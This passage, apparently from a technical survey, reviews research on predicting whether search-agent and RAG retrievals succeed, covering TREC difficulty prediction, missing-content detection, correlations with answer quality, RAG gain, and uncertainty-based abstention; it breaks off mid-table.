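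Short lists hurt some predictors more than others. A-Pair-Ratio was designed to compare the top results with results much further down, but with only ten results it has to compare the first five with the next five, which may be nearly as good. REF also loses information because the original and reranked lists contain the same ten items, so their overlap at depth 10 is always complete and only the order can differ. Reranking also can't recover the right page if it was eleventh in the original ranking.

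For rewording, the agent sends the query in two or three versions and measures how far the results overlap, using only their web addresses. This doubles or triples the number of searches, and a wrong answer that stays stable across versions still passes as a good one. The reading predictors use model calls instead, and they are the only ones in the table that check whether the extract contains the fact the agent is looking for. If the tool's snippet leaves out the paragraph that states the answer, a model that judges only the snippet will report a failure that the agent could have fixed by opening the page.

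## Tests on collections with human relevance judgments

The oldest way to test a predictor uses a fixed set of documents, a set of written information needs (topics), and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A retriever runs a search for each topic, the predictor estimates how well each search went, and researchers compare these estimates with scores computed from the judgments.

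The usual score is average precision. At each rank that holds a relevant document, the researchers compute the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant. They add up these shares and divide by the number of relevant documents in the collection. If four documents are relevant and the retriever puts two at ranks 1 and 4 but misses the others, the average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.375. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all topics.

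Average precision suits a person working through a long list better than it suits an agent. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant documents, and the retriever puts ten of them in the top ten places but never finds the rest. The average precision is 0.1, the same as for a topic whose only relevant document is ranked tenth. An agent that reads the top three results gets three relevant documents in the first case and none in the second, but a predictor that matched average precision perfectly would give both searches the same score.

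### The Robust track

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation for search researchers, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Robust track focused on topics that search engines handled badly. In 2004, entrants had to run searches on 250 topics and rank the topics by predicted difficulty, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2004). The topics included 50 that the organisers had identified as difficult the year before and 50 new ones (NIST, *TREC 2004 Robust Track Guidelines*, 2004).

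The final evaluation used 249 topics. The organisers dropped one of the new topics because it turned out to have no relevant document in the collection, so computing its average precision would have meant dividing by zero. That topic was the track's only natural case of a missing answer.

Kwok, Grunfeld and colleagues (2004), in *TREC2004 Robust Track Experiments using PIRCS*, trained a regression model on 200 old topics to predict the ranking of the 49 new ones, using simple features such as how many documents contain each query word. Their retrieval results also show how often searches failed outright. With short queries on the 100 topics from 2003, their basic search put no relevant document in the first ten results for 12 topics. About three quarters of the pairs of topics therefore contain no failure, so a rank correlation mostly measures whether a predictor can tell good results from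 better ones.

In their results, query expansion improved the average but also caused more failures. Query expansion takes frequent words from the first results, adds them to the query and searches again, so if the first results are bad, the added words are bad too. On the 50 hard topics, with sentence-long queries, it raised mean average precision from 0.118 to 0.152. It also raised the number of topics on which an agent reading the first ten documents would find nothing relevant, from 7 to 15.

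Prediction was harder in the 2005 track. The organisers took 50 topics that had proved difficult on one collection and ran them on another, a set of news articles called AQUAINT. The overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2005) reports that prediction "remains a challenging task" and that methods trained on other collections did not generalise well, since difficulty depends on more than the topics. *Juru at TREC 2005* (Yom-Tov, Carmel and colleagues, 2005) applied a predictor trained on one collection to AQUAINT and found that the difficult topics were not consistently difficult on both. How hard a query is depends on the collection, which is a problem for any developer who hopes to judge an agent's queries without looking at what the agent is searching.

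One entry, from a Johns Hopkins University team, used the difference between the scores of the first and hundredth documents, similar to the score gap that Holdcroft and colleagues later tested on dense retrievers. The team called the result not competitive. A team from RMIT University worked out which documents tend to come up for randomly generated queries. If a query's results closely followed that order, the team judged the query to be poor, since it was retrieving documents that come up for almost anything. Kwok's team entered again but judged its predictions too inaccurate to improve its own searches, so it kept the two tasks separate. This is probably the most informative of the three results, because the team had good reason to use a predictor that worked.

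### Whether the words of a query agree

The best-documented entry from 2004 came from IBM's research lab in Haifa. In *Juru at TREC 2004*, Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004) started from the observation that when a query works, most of its words contribute to the final ranking. They compared two kinds of failure. A question about the effect of the Chunnel, the tunnel under the English Channel, on the British economy and way of life brought up many documents containing "British", "life", "style" and "economy", but "Chunnel", the one word that mattered, had little influence on the ranking. A request for accounts of selfless heroic acts failed for the opposite reason. Its words do not appear together in the relevant documents, so each word brought up a few results of its own.

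To measure this, the predictor runs the full query and keeps the top ten documents. It then runs each word as its own sub-query, along with pairs of related words that occur close together, and counts how many of those ten documents also appear in each sub-query's top ten. For the query "Cornell change world", "Cornell" alone might share six documents with the full query, "world" one and "change" none. The predictor also records how common each word is, on a coarse logarithmic scale.

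Queries vary in length, so the researchers built two methods for turning a varying number of these counts into a prediction. The histogram version records which overlaps from 0 to 10 occur at least once (0, 1 and 6 in the example) and applies weights learned from topics with known results. The tree version takes the sub-queries one at a time, starting with the rarest, and uses each one's overlap and frequency to choose a branch. The score starts at 1. Each left turn divides it by 1.5 and each right turn multiplies it by 1.2, so right, left, right gives 0.96. The final prediction is the average over 50 such trees.

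The histogram weights were consistent with the original observation. When most sub-queries shared only two documents with the full query, the model predicted about three relevant documents in the top ten. Its highest predictions, close to ten out of ten, were for queries with both medium and high overlaps.

Yom-Tov and colleagues tested both versions on 200 topics over a TREC collection of 528,155 documents, mostly news, and on 100 topics over a web collection of about 1.7 million pages. They split the topics into four groups and tested on each group after training on the other three. The table shows Kendall's τ between predicted and actual average precision.

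| Collection | Query | Tree | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Short title | 0.284 | 0.161 |
| TREC | Full sentence | 0.222 | 0.357 |
| Web | Short title | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| Web | Full sentence | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Both together | Short title | 0.323 | 0.216 |
| Both together | Full sentence | 0.273 | 0.421 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.357 means the predictor ordered 68% of topic pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.093 means 55%. Guessing would get 50%. With so few web topics, a predictor unrelated to search quality would have a τ within about 0.14 of zero 95% of the time, so the lowest web figures may be due to chance.

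The highest figure, 0.421, comes from pooling the two collections. The researchers credit the larger amount of training data, and they may well be right. But if searches generally went better on one collection than on the other, a predictor could also gain simply by recognising which collection a query came from, which the word frequencies might reveal. Chen and colleagues describe the same danger in pooling for evidence checks. Reporting the shared predictor's results separately for each collection would settle the question.

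The method is attractive for an agent's developer because it needs no scores, embeddings or document text, only the list of documents that each search returns and a rough count of how many documents contain each word or word pair. It could therefore work with a commercial search tool that returns only web addresses, if the developer took the counts from another corpus. However, it requires an extra search for every word and word pair, and it is unclear whether a modern search engine's results for "change" alone would be informative.

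### Deleting the relevant documents

The same lab's predictor also led to the closest early test of what a search agent needs, in the setting of company search. According to IBM's patent filing *Detection of missing content in a searchable repository*, searches of a company's own documents often fail because the document the employee expects doesn't exist or can't be found by searching. The people who run the search engine are often also responsible for the documents, so they want to know what to add.

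IBM defines a missing content topic as one with no relevant document in the collection, so every result is irrelevant "no matter what the query is". A missing content query is any query about such a topic. This matters for an agent because rewording can fix a badly phrased query but can't help when the collection has no relevant documents.

The experiment used the same TREC collection of 528,155 documents, with 400 queries. IBM deleted all the known relevant documents for 166 of the queries and kept those for the other 234. It then retrained the tree predictor to identify the 166 queries, rather than estimate average precision, using the same overlaps and word frequencies. IBM trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times.

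The detector did poorly by itself because, according to IBM, it grouped easy queries with queries with missing content. This makes some sense for a predictor based on agreement. Yom-Tov and colleagues had already noticed that complete agreement among a query's words can be a bad sign, as in the Chunnel case, and many easy queries presumably have high agreement too. NQC has a similar problem when scores are flat, since the list may contain five good passages or none.

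IBM's remedy was to run two predictors in sequence. The ordinary difficulty predictor runs first, and if it rates the query as easy, the user gets the results. Only the remaining queries go to the missing-content detector. IBM plotted failures caught against false alarms for this combination, which it describes as extremely efficient.

The result suggests that a signal trained to rank queries by difficulty does not necessarily detect missing content, and that the two kinds of signal may need to be used together. Most of the correlations in this literature concern retrieval quality rather than missing content.

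This success should be treated with some caution because 41.5% of the queries in the experiment had no answer, and a detector's warnings are less reliable when such queries are rarer. On IBM's mix, a detector that caught 80% of the queries without answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag about 133 unanswerable queries and 23 answerable ones, so 85% of its warnings would be right. If only one search in twenty lacked an answer, about 30% of the same detector's warnings would be right. An administrator can tolerate that error rate because IBM's system groups the failed queries by subject and reports whole clusters. If forty employees ask about parental leave and the detector flags thirty of them, the missing page is obvious even though several individual warnings may be wrong. An agent, however, has to judge each search individually.

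The first stage also lets through any query that looks easy, so one that strongly matches the wrong subject, as "Multiport Communications Interface" did when the intended subject was the telephone company MCI, might never reach the detector. The deletions also removed only documents that people had judged relevant. TREC's assessors read the documents that participating systems ranked highly and treat the rest as irrelevant, so a few of the 166 queries may still have had an answer in the collection, which would make the detector look slightly worse than it was.

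### How much correlation is enough

A correlation above zero shows that a predictor contains some information about retrieval quality, but a system may still do better by ignoring it. Suppose that search engine A gives better results than engine B on 65% of queries, and that a predictor picks the better of two searches 60% of the time, which corresponds to a τ of 0.2. If all mistakes are equally bad, the system does better by always using A. The predictor would need a τ of 0.3 to match that policy. The same reasoning applies to abstention, where the alternative is to answer every time, which is hard to improve on when most searches succeed.

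Hauff and colleagues (2010), in *Query performance prediction: Evaluation contrasted with effectiveness*, simulated predictors whose correlation with search quality they could raise step by step. They used these predictors to decide whether to expand a query and which of several search systems to trust. They found that many existing predictors did not correlate strongly enough with search quality to improve the results reliably in either case. The experiments did not include abstention, so they give no threshold for an agent, but they show that a predictor can correlate significantly with search quality without being useful.

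In the abstract of a 2010 tutorial, which Paper Digest reproduces, two of the IBM researchers, Carmel and Yom-Tov, wrote that the quality of the best predictors was still too low for wide use. They listed missing content, ambiguous queries and mismatched vocabulary among the causes of the difficulty.

Another problem is that the usual correlation test has one query per topic, so it can't separate a hard topic from a badly worded query. Thomas, Scholer and colleagues (2017) separated the two in *Task and Query Difficulty in Performance Prediction*, using 28,869 queries for 100 tasks, with five rankers and six pre-retrieval predictors. The predictors responded more to a change of task than to a change of wording, and the researchers concluded that the estimates were not especially useful. An agent that has just rewritten its query needs to judge whether the new version is better than the old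 one. Because the task is the same for both, much of what the predictors detect doesn't help.

*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* makes a similar argument about correlation. A system choosing among 30 wordings needs to find one good wording, and the order of the other 29 hardly matters. The paper also cites Ganguly and colleagues, who found that how good a predictor appears depends on the retriever, the measure of search quality and the number of results it counts. Two studies can therefore rank the same predictors differently even if neither made a mistake.

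*Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* tested a wide range of predictors on several judged collections and found that their accuracy depended mostly on the collection and secondarily on the ranker. Some predictors did moderately well on the Robust collection and on a large crawl of US government websites, but not on an older web collection or on MS MARCO, which consists of real Bing queries and web passages. Using the predictions to choose how to process each query brought only marginal gains. The complaint in the 2005 overview still applied twenty years after the first Robust track, at least to predictors that rely on scores and statistics.

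### Predictors that copy the assessor

Recent work has improved these correlations in two ways. One is to use information from related queries. In *RAQG-QPP*, Tian and colleagues tested their rewordings on topics from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks and report gains of up to 30% over the best earlier method that used rewordings, with neural rankers such as MonoT5. A 30% gain on a τ of 0.3, for example, would raise it only to 0.39, which means putting about 70% of topic pairs in the right order instead of 65%. The two tracks also have only 43 and 54 judged topics. On 43 topics, a worthless predictor will score above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance about one time in twenty.

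The other way is to have a language model judge relevance in place of a human assessor. QPP-GenRE, which labels each passage and then computes the quality measure from its own labels, beat the earlier predictors on the deep learning tracks of 2019 to 2022, with both word-matching and neural rankers. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* describes methods of this type as effective but requiring a lot of computation. Their advantage isn't surprising, because the test measures how well a predictor reproduces a number derived from human relevance labels. These methods predict the labels directly, while NQC infers quality from how the retrieval scores are distributed.

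The relevance labels may not measure what an agent needs. TREC's assessors have traditionally counted a document as relevant if they would use any part of it in writing a report on the topic. By that standard, the biography that Search-R1 retrieved would very likely count as relevant to a topic on Chris Cornell's songs. Assessors also judge each document separately, so the labels can't show a broken chain like the one in the *Parasite* example. A language model that imitated the assessors perfectly would have both limits. It would reliably detect off-topic results, which has some value, but it could rate a search as excellent when the one fact the user wanted was missing.

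The labels also don't record whether a document is true or why someone wrote it. The newspaper articles in the Robust collection were published before anyone wrote the topics, so no author could have tailored an article to them. On the web, however, many authors watch the rankings and modify their pages to rank higher for the queries they care about, as Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*. This can make retrieval worse even when the modified pages are of high quality. A page that repeats every word of a popular query would tend to come up for the full query and for each word alone, and a predictor that measures agreement among the words could then score the search as successful.

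## Studies that correlate predictors with answer quality

Newer studies correlate predictors with the quality of the answer that a language model gives after reading the passages, instead of with relevance labels. These studies need only questions with known answers, and answer quality is closer to what users of a search agent care about. But answer quality depends on more than the search. A model may answer correctly without a relevant passage because the fact was in its training data, or answer incorrectly from a passage that states the fact.

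Researchers usually score an answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "Prince Charles", the correct answer "Charles, Prince of Wales" gets an exact match score of 0. Its F1 is 0.67, because two of its four words are in the reference and it contains both of the reference's words.

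### The first search and the final answer

Tian and colleagues tested two agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Both agents start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but R1-Searcher learned to search on different question sets, so Natural Questions was new to it. After each search, the agent read the top three passages from BM25, BM25 reranked by MonoT5, or the dense retriever E5.

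Better retrieval helped on average. Search-R1's F1 rose from 0.42 with BM25 to 0.57 with E5, while its average number of searches fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Predicting which individual questions an agent would answer well was much harder. The researchers correlated the F1 of the final answer with each predictor's value for the first query and with the number of searches. The table gives Spearman's ρ for both, using the best predictor in each case.

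| Agent and signal | BM25 | MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, best predictor | 0.13 (NQC) | 0.24 (MaxScore) | 0.25 (A-Pair-Ratio) |
| Search-R1, number of searches | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| R1-Searcher, best predictor | 0.12 (NQC) | 0.17 (MaxScore) | 0.09 (MaxScore) |
| R1-Searcher, number of searches | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

Tian and colleagues call these correlations weak and note that predictors can achieve correlations above 0.5 on ordinary retrieval tasks. If both quantities were normally distributed, a predictor with a ρ of 0.25 would put about 58% of pairs of questions in the right order, and one with a ρ of 0.5 about 67%.

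The results also depended on the agent. With E5, A-Pair-Ratio was the best of four predictors for Search-R1, with a correlation of 0.25, but the worst for R1-Searcher, at 0.03. The researchers suggest that Search-R1 makes better use of what it reads, so poor retrieval hurts it more. They describe all their correlations as significant, but with 3,610 questions a correlation must be about 0.033 from zero to pass the usual 5% test. The 0.03 is slightly below that threshold, and the 0.01 for NQC with MonoT5 and R1-Searcher is well below it.

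In five of the six set-ups, the number of searches predicted answer quality better than any QPP method did. Counting searches takes almost no computation and works with any search tool. The full count is available only when the agent stops, whereas a predictor can give a warning after the first search. A developer could still treat a third or fourth search as a reason for caution.

Hard questions probably lead to both the extra searches and the bad answers, so the correlation doesn't establish that the searches cause the bad answers. Tian and colleagues think the searches do some damage too, because useless passages add noise to the text the model reasons from. The Cornell transcript fits that explanation, since Search-R1's third search brought in the wrong answer.

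Predicted quality also fell from the first search to the fifth for both agents and every predictor except NQC with MonoT5, a pairing the researchers already distrusted. This fall is hard to interpret because the average for the first search covers every question on which the agent searched, while the average for the fifth covers only those still unresolved after four. The researchers suggest that questions settled early have queries closer to what the user asked. If so, the average would fall as those questions dropped out, even if each query were no worse than the one before it. Following the same questions from one search to the next would show whether the fall comes from worse queries or from the change in which questions remain.

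Using only the first query also puts the predictors at a disadvantage, because an agent can recover from a bad first search or, as in the Cornell case, find a misleading passage in a later one. The researchers expect that combining predictions from all the searches might raise the correlation.

### Useful passages and good answers

In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald predict two targets separately, because an answer can be good even when the passages didn't help. The first target is the F1 of the answer given with passages. The second is that F1 minus the F1 of the closed-book answer, which is a simple form of RAG gain.

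One of their examples is a question about who won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Without any passages, the model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar". The retrieved passage described the player's record six awards but did not include his name, and with it in the prompt, the model no longer answered correctly. Human assessors had good reason to call the passage relevant, but its RAG gain was negative.

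This experiment used ordinary RAG with a single search, again on the 3,610 questions. The model, a compressed Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, read two passages and had to answer in at most five words. Among the single predictors, box volume with MonoT5 correlated best with both answer quality (ρ = 0.30) and RAG gain (ρ = 0.20). No predictor was best for all three retrievers. NQC with MonoT5 had a correlation of −0.13 with answer quality, so a warning based on low NQC scores would have been slightly more likely to flag better answers than worse ones.

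The researchers then combined predictors by linear regression, fitting a weight for each one on 8,757 other questions from the same collection. The table shows Spearman's ρ for BM25, MonoT5 and E5, in that order.

| Signals in the regression | RAG gain | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| QPP predictors | 0.21, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.29, 0.30 |
| All signals available before generation | 0.24, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.31 |
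| Answer perplexity alone | 0.15, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.29 |
| All signals, including answer perplexity | 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.39, 0.40 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens (words or word pieces) of its answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each has a perplexity of 1.11. If the second probability drops to 0.4, the perplexity rises to 1.67. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Any system that can see the token probabilities can calculate perplexity with almost no extra computation, but only after the model has written the answer.

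Answer perplexity and the QPP predictors seem to measure different things. With E5 as the retriever, each had a ρ of about 0.29 with answer quality, and together they reached 0.39. But perplexity alone did much worse at predicting RAG gain. This makes sense because a model can be confident in an answer it would have given anyway. A misleading passage can also make it confident. After reading an article that names Eric Clapton as the singer, a model may well give "Eric Clapton" a probability close to 1.

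The same calculation applied to the passages gives context perplexity, which measures how unexpected they are to the model after it reads the question. It requires no answer, and the model has to process the passages anyway, but a hosted model may not return the probabilities it assigns to its input. Adding context perplexity to the QPP predictors raised the correlation with answer quality from 0.25 to 0.28 with BM25, a significant improvement, and by less with the other two retrievers. Adding it improved the prediction of RAG gain only with BM25.

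Low context perplexity may not be a good sign, because a passage that repeats what the model learned in training should have lower perplexity than one that supplies a missing fact. This may be why context perplexity predicted answer quality better than it predicted RAG gain.

A related measure removes some of that problem. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that answer accuracy correlates with the pointwise mutual information between a passage d and a question q:

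PMI(d, q) = ln P(d | q) − ln P(d) = ln P(q | d) − ln P(q)

The first form starts from the same quantity as context perplexity and subtracts how likely the passage is without the question. A passage full of rare names has high perplexity after any question, but its PMI is high only if this particular question makes the passage more likely. Even so, PMI measures how closely the two texts are connected, and Cornell's biography is closely connected to a question about one of his songs.

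Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald also tried readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length and word difficulty, and a model trained to rate passages without seeing the question. Neither added much. The number of passages mattered more. As they increased it from two to ten with E5, the signals available before generation became less accurate, while answer perplexity improved until adding the other signals to it made little difference. A developer whose agent reads long lists of results would therefore probably gain more from answer perplexity than from the usual QPP predictors.

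### Predicting RAG gain

Huly, Carmel and Kurland (2025) introduced RAG gain as a prediction target in *Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion*. In text completion, a model continues a text and the real continuation serves as the reference, so no one has to write questions or answers. RAG gain is the drop in that continuation's perplexity when the model also has retrieved passages. The researchers trained predictors for this task using the retrieved results, and these did much better than predictors designed for document search. Combining the trained predictors with signals from the model's next-token probabilities worked significantly better than using those signals alone.

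Dado and colleagues moved the idea to question answering. They define the gain as

gain = log[(Q(with passages) + ε) / (Q(closed-book) + ε)]

where Q measures the quality of an answer against the reference and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Raising Q from 0.4 to 0.8 gives the same gain as raising it from 0.001 to 0.002, because both double it. In the second case both answers are almost certainly wrong, so a large gain doesn't always mean that the passages rescued the answer.

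They measured Q in three ways, each with a small neural network: the similarity of the two answers' E5 embeddings, a cross-encoder's similarity score, and an entailment model's estimate of whether the answer follows from the reference. The two language models were Falcon3 (10 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each received the top five passages that BM25 or E5 retrieved from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HotpotQA (questions that usually need two passages), with 3,600 test questions from each.

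With Falcon and BM25, the average gain was positive on all three sets, but most gains were close to zero, and on HotpotQA, the passages made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions. Whether retrieval appears to help can depend on the measure of answer quality, which also limits how meaningful a predictor of gain trained on that measure can be. When Llama answered Natural Questions with BM25 passages, average quality rose from 0.31 to 0.35 as measured by the cross-encoder, but fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as measured by the entailment model.

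The table gives the range of Pearson's r between predicted and actual gain over all combinations of model, retriever, question set and quality measure.

| Predictor | Cost beyond the search itself | Range of r |
|---|---|---|
| Average IDF, SCQ, VAR | Almost nothing | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| NQC, WIG, SMV and variants | Almost nothing | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| REF | A cross-encoder reranks 100 passages | 0.07 to 0.31 |
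| Bert-Ret | A small model reads the question and five passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Internal Prober | The language model reads two prompts but writes nothing | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Two answers | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Entailment | Two answers and a small model | 0.08 to 0.49 |
| Bert-Gen with one answer | One answer and a small model | 0.30 to 0.72 |
| Bert-Gen with both answers | Two answers and a small model | 0.45 to 0.89 |

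The pre-retrieval predictors had almost no correlation with answer quality. Rare words may help a retriever find the right article, but they don't show whether the model could answer without it. The predictors based on retrieval scores mostly had correlations between 0.1 and 0.2, even though the researchers had chosen the best list length for each on separate questions. With BM25, the versions without the corpus score often did better. On Natural Questions with Falcon and the embedding measure, for example, not dividing by the corpus score raised NQC's correlation from 0.11 to 0.20.

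Bert-Ret, which processes the question and the passages as one text, significantly outperformed every less resource-intensive predictor in 34 of the 36 combinations. It needs few resources to run but far more to train. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination, using 24,000 questions with known answers and comparing the language model's answers with and without passages. A team with a private collection would have to produce similar data.

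The uncertainty predictor uses the model's own probabilities. At each token, entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

The predictor takes the highest entropy in the closed-book answer and subtracts the highest entropy in the answer with passages, so the predicted gain is large when the passages remove the model's uncertainty. The researchers say this works well in most cases, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55, but fewer than half of the combinations in their results reach 0.35. For the same Llama answers to Natural Questions with BM25, r was 0.35 under the embedding measure and −0.02 under the cross-encoder. The predictor also doesn't check whether the passages are right, so a misleading passage that makes the model certain of a wrong answer can also produce a large predicted gain.

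The entailment predictor scores how well the passages support each answer and takes the difference between the scores. It doesn't account for what the model learned in training, which the researchers think is why it often does worse than uncertainty. A closed-book answer that is correct but absent from the passages gets a low entailment score, so the predictor overestimates how much the passages helped.

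The Internal Prober gives the language model two prompts, one with the question alone and one with the passages as well. Before the model writes anything, the method predicts the quality of the answer to each prompt from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at the end of that prompt. The gain is the ratio of the two predicted qualities. An ordinary probe only reads hidden states, but this one also trains two small sets of extra weights, one for each prompt, that change how the model processes the text. The original weights stay fixed.

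Because the model doesn't have to write two answers, the method avoids 82% to 95% of the computation for generating text. In a test with Falcon on TriviaQA, the predictions improved when the model wrote a few words first. Most of the improvement came from the first few tokens, with little after the eighth. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model through a commercial API can't apply it.

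Bert-Gen is Bert-Ret with one or both answers added to its input. With both, it was significantly better than every other method in every combination. Its highest correlations call for caution because they all used the embedding measure, which may reward an answer for resembling a short reference in length and format. A model that receives both answers could learn to detect such differences without identifying which answer is true. Under the entailment measure, its correlations were lower, between 0.45 and 0.70.

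The one-answer version of Bert-Gen that reads the closed-book answer, along with the question and passages, deserves more attention. Dado and colleagues describe the Internal Prober as better than the one-answer versions, but in their results this version had a higher correlation than the prober in 29 of the 36 combinations. It takes fairly little compute, because the model writes one answer from a short prompt, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

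But the predictor may not be detecting bad searches. The gain measures how much better the answer is with the passages than without them. When the closed-book answer is poor, almost any reasonable passage will help, so a predictor that identifies poor closed-book answers can do well with little information about the passages. The study doesn't test a predictor that uses the closed-book answer but not the passages, which would show how much of the correlation comes from the search.

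### The usefulness of each passage

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) predict whether the final answer will be wrong by first estimating how useful each passage is to a particular model. One example is the question of who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba McEntire. A passage about the duet led the model to the right answer, Linda Davis. A passage about a different song on one of McEntire's albums led it to answer "Trisha Yearwood".

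To collect training data, they gave the model each passage separately and asked it to answer. The passage's utility is

v = (a + e) / 2

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and e, between 0 and 1, is an entailment model's estimate of how well the passage supports the answer. They then trained a small BERT model to predict utility from the question and the passage. For two passages retrieved for the same question, training penalises the model unless it scores the more useful one higher by a set margin. A second part of the training teaches it to predict whether the answer will be correct. The final warning depends on the highest predicted utility among the five passages.

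When the model answers wrongly, this definition of utility gives the passage a v of 0.5 if it fully supports the wrong answer, but close to 0 if it is irrelevant. The ranking part of the training therefore rewards ranking a misleading passage above an irrelevant one, although the part that predicts correctness works against this. Leaving out the ranking part lowered the average AUROC on the development questions from 0.79 to 0.77 for one language model and from 0.81 to 0.78 for another, but raised it slightly for a third, so the flaw doesn't seem to do much harm on these questions.

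The study compared this method with several estimates of the model's own uncertainty, including answer perplexity, semantic entropy and p(true). Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven answers name one singer, two name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80 (with natural logarithms and equally weighted answers). It is 0 if all ten agree. The p(true) score is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when prompted to judge whether its main answer is true. The prompt contains 20 worked examples, followed by the main answer and the ten samples.

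The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), in that order. RefuNQ contains unanswerable questions about things that don't exist.

| Signal | Natural Questions | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer perplexity | 0.64, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.51, 0.60, 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70, 0.71, 0.66 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.61 |
| p(true) | 0.73, 0.79, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.67, 0.68 |
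| Passage utility | 0.72, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.82, 0.80 |

On Natural Questions, passage utility performed about as well as p(true) with much less computation, since a small model reads each passage only once. On RefuNQ, passage utility was clearly better. The researchers suspect that a model without the relevant knowledge answers confidently and then fails to detect its mistake when judging its own answer. Warnings are most useful in this situation, so the result is one of the more encouraging ones for abstention. However, p(true) did better on TriviaQA with Llama, scoring 0.88 to passage utility's 0.78.

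The study counts a model's refusal as a wrong answer. If Gemma replies that the passages don't contain the information, the study credits a predictor for flagging an error, even though the model has already done what the user would want. The AUROC therefore combines a predictor's ability to detect wrong answers that would mislead the user with its ability to anticipate refusals that would happen anyway. Separate figures for the two would be more useful to a developer.

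Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also measured accuracy when the system declined to answer the 20% of questions with the lowest predicted utility. For the largest model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 65% on all questions to 74% on those it still answered. Out of every 100 questions, the system declined about 14 that the model would have got wrong and 6 that it would have got right.

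Taking the highest utility assumes that one good passage is enough. That assumption suits these questions, whose answers are often in a single Wikipedia passage, but not questions like the *Parasite* one, which need two. The researchers say such questions may require a more complex way of combining the scores. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) instead estimate uncertainty for systems that combine retrieval with reasoning. Across five such systems, their method improved AUROC by more than 5% on average over the best earlier uncertainty methods, and improved two measures of abstention by about 5%.

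### Why a good predictor can correlate poorly

A predictor can be good at detecting failed searches and still have a low correlation with answer quality. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 searches return sufficient evidence. The model answers 510 of those 600 questions correctly and misuses the evidence on the other 90. It also answers 140 of the remaining 400 correctly from memory. A perfect detector of failed searches would then have a correlation of only 0.51 with the correctness of the answers.

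An imperfect predictor would correlate less strongly with answer quality. If its correlation with search success is 0.5, and it is related to the answer only through the search, multiplying 0.5 by the correlation between search success and answer quality gives about 0.26. That is close to the best result for Search-R1. A-Pair-Ratio could be nearly as good at judging an agent's searches as predictors are at judging ordinary ones, or it could be much worse, and we can't tell which from answer quality alone. Repeating the test on questions that the model gets wrong from memory would remove one confounder, because the model can answer some other questions without searching.

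The models in these question-answering experiments had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Larger models usually remember more facts, so their answers are probably an even weaker sign of whether a search worked. F1 scoring also adds noise because it penalises correct answers that are worded differently than the reference answer.

Predictors that use the answer have the reverse problem, since they can do well just because the model remembers the fact, as it might with Bong's year of birth. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that methods for reducing false statements often conflate an answer's truth with its faithfulness to the retrieved evidence. A company whose agent must cite the company's documents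 may want it to abstain even when it remembers the correct answer, but someone asking a trivia question probably wouldn't.

RAG gain is a poor target for either of them. If the model is right both with and without the passages, the gain is about zero and the agent should usually answer. If it is wrong both times, the gain is also about zero, but the agent should search again or abstain. A negative gain means that the model should have ignored the passages and answered from memory, so abstaining would lose a correct answer. Predicted answer quality separates the first two cases, which even a perfect predictor of RAG gain could not do, so it is the better basis for deciding when to abstain if the aim is to avoid wrong answers.

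## Tests with a new retriever, corpus or kind of question

In most experiments so far, researchers tested a predictor with the same retriever, collection and type of question they had tuned it on. Once an agent is in use, the company might replace its embedding model or add new documents, or users might start asking questions nobody planned for. The predictor may then stop ranking good searches above bad ones, or it may still rank them correctly while its scores shift so that the developer's chosen threshold no longer suits them.

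### Same order, wrong threshold

Suppose a system abstains whenever its predictor's score falls below 0.68, a threshold that worked on an old collection. The table gives made-up scores for six searches on that collection and six on a new one, where every score is 0.25 lower.

| Collection | Successful searches | Failed searches |
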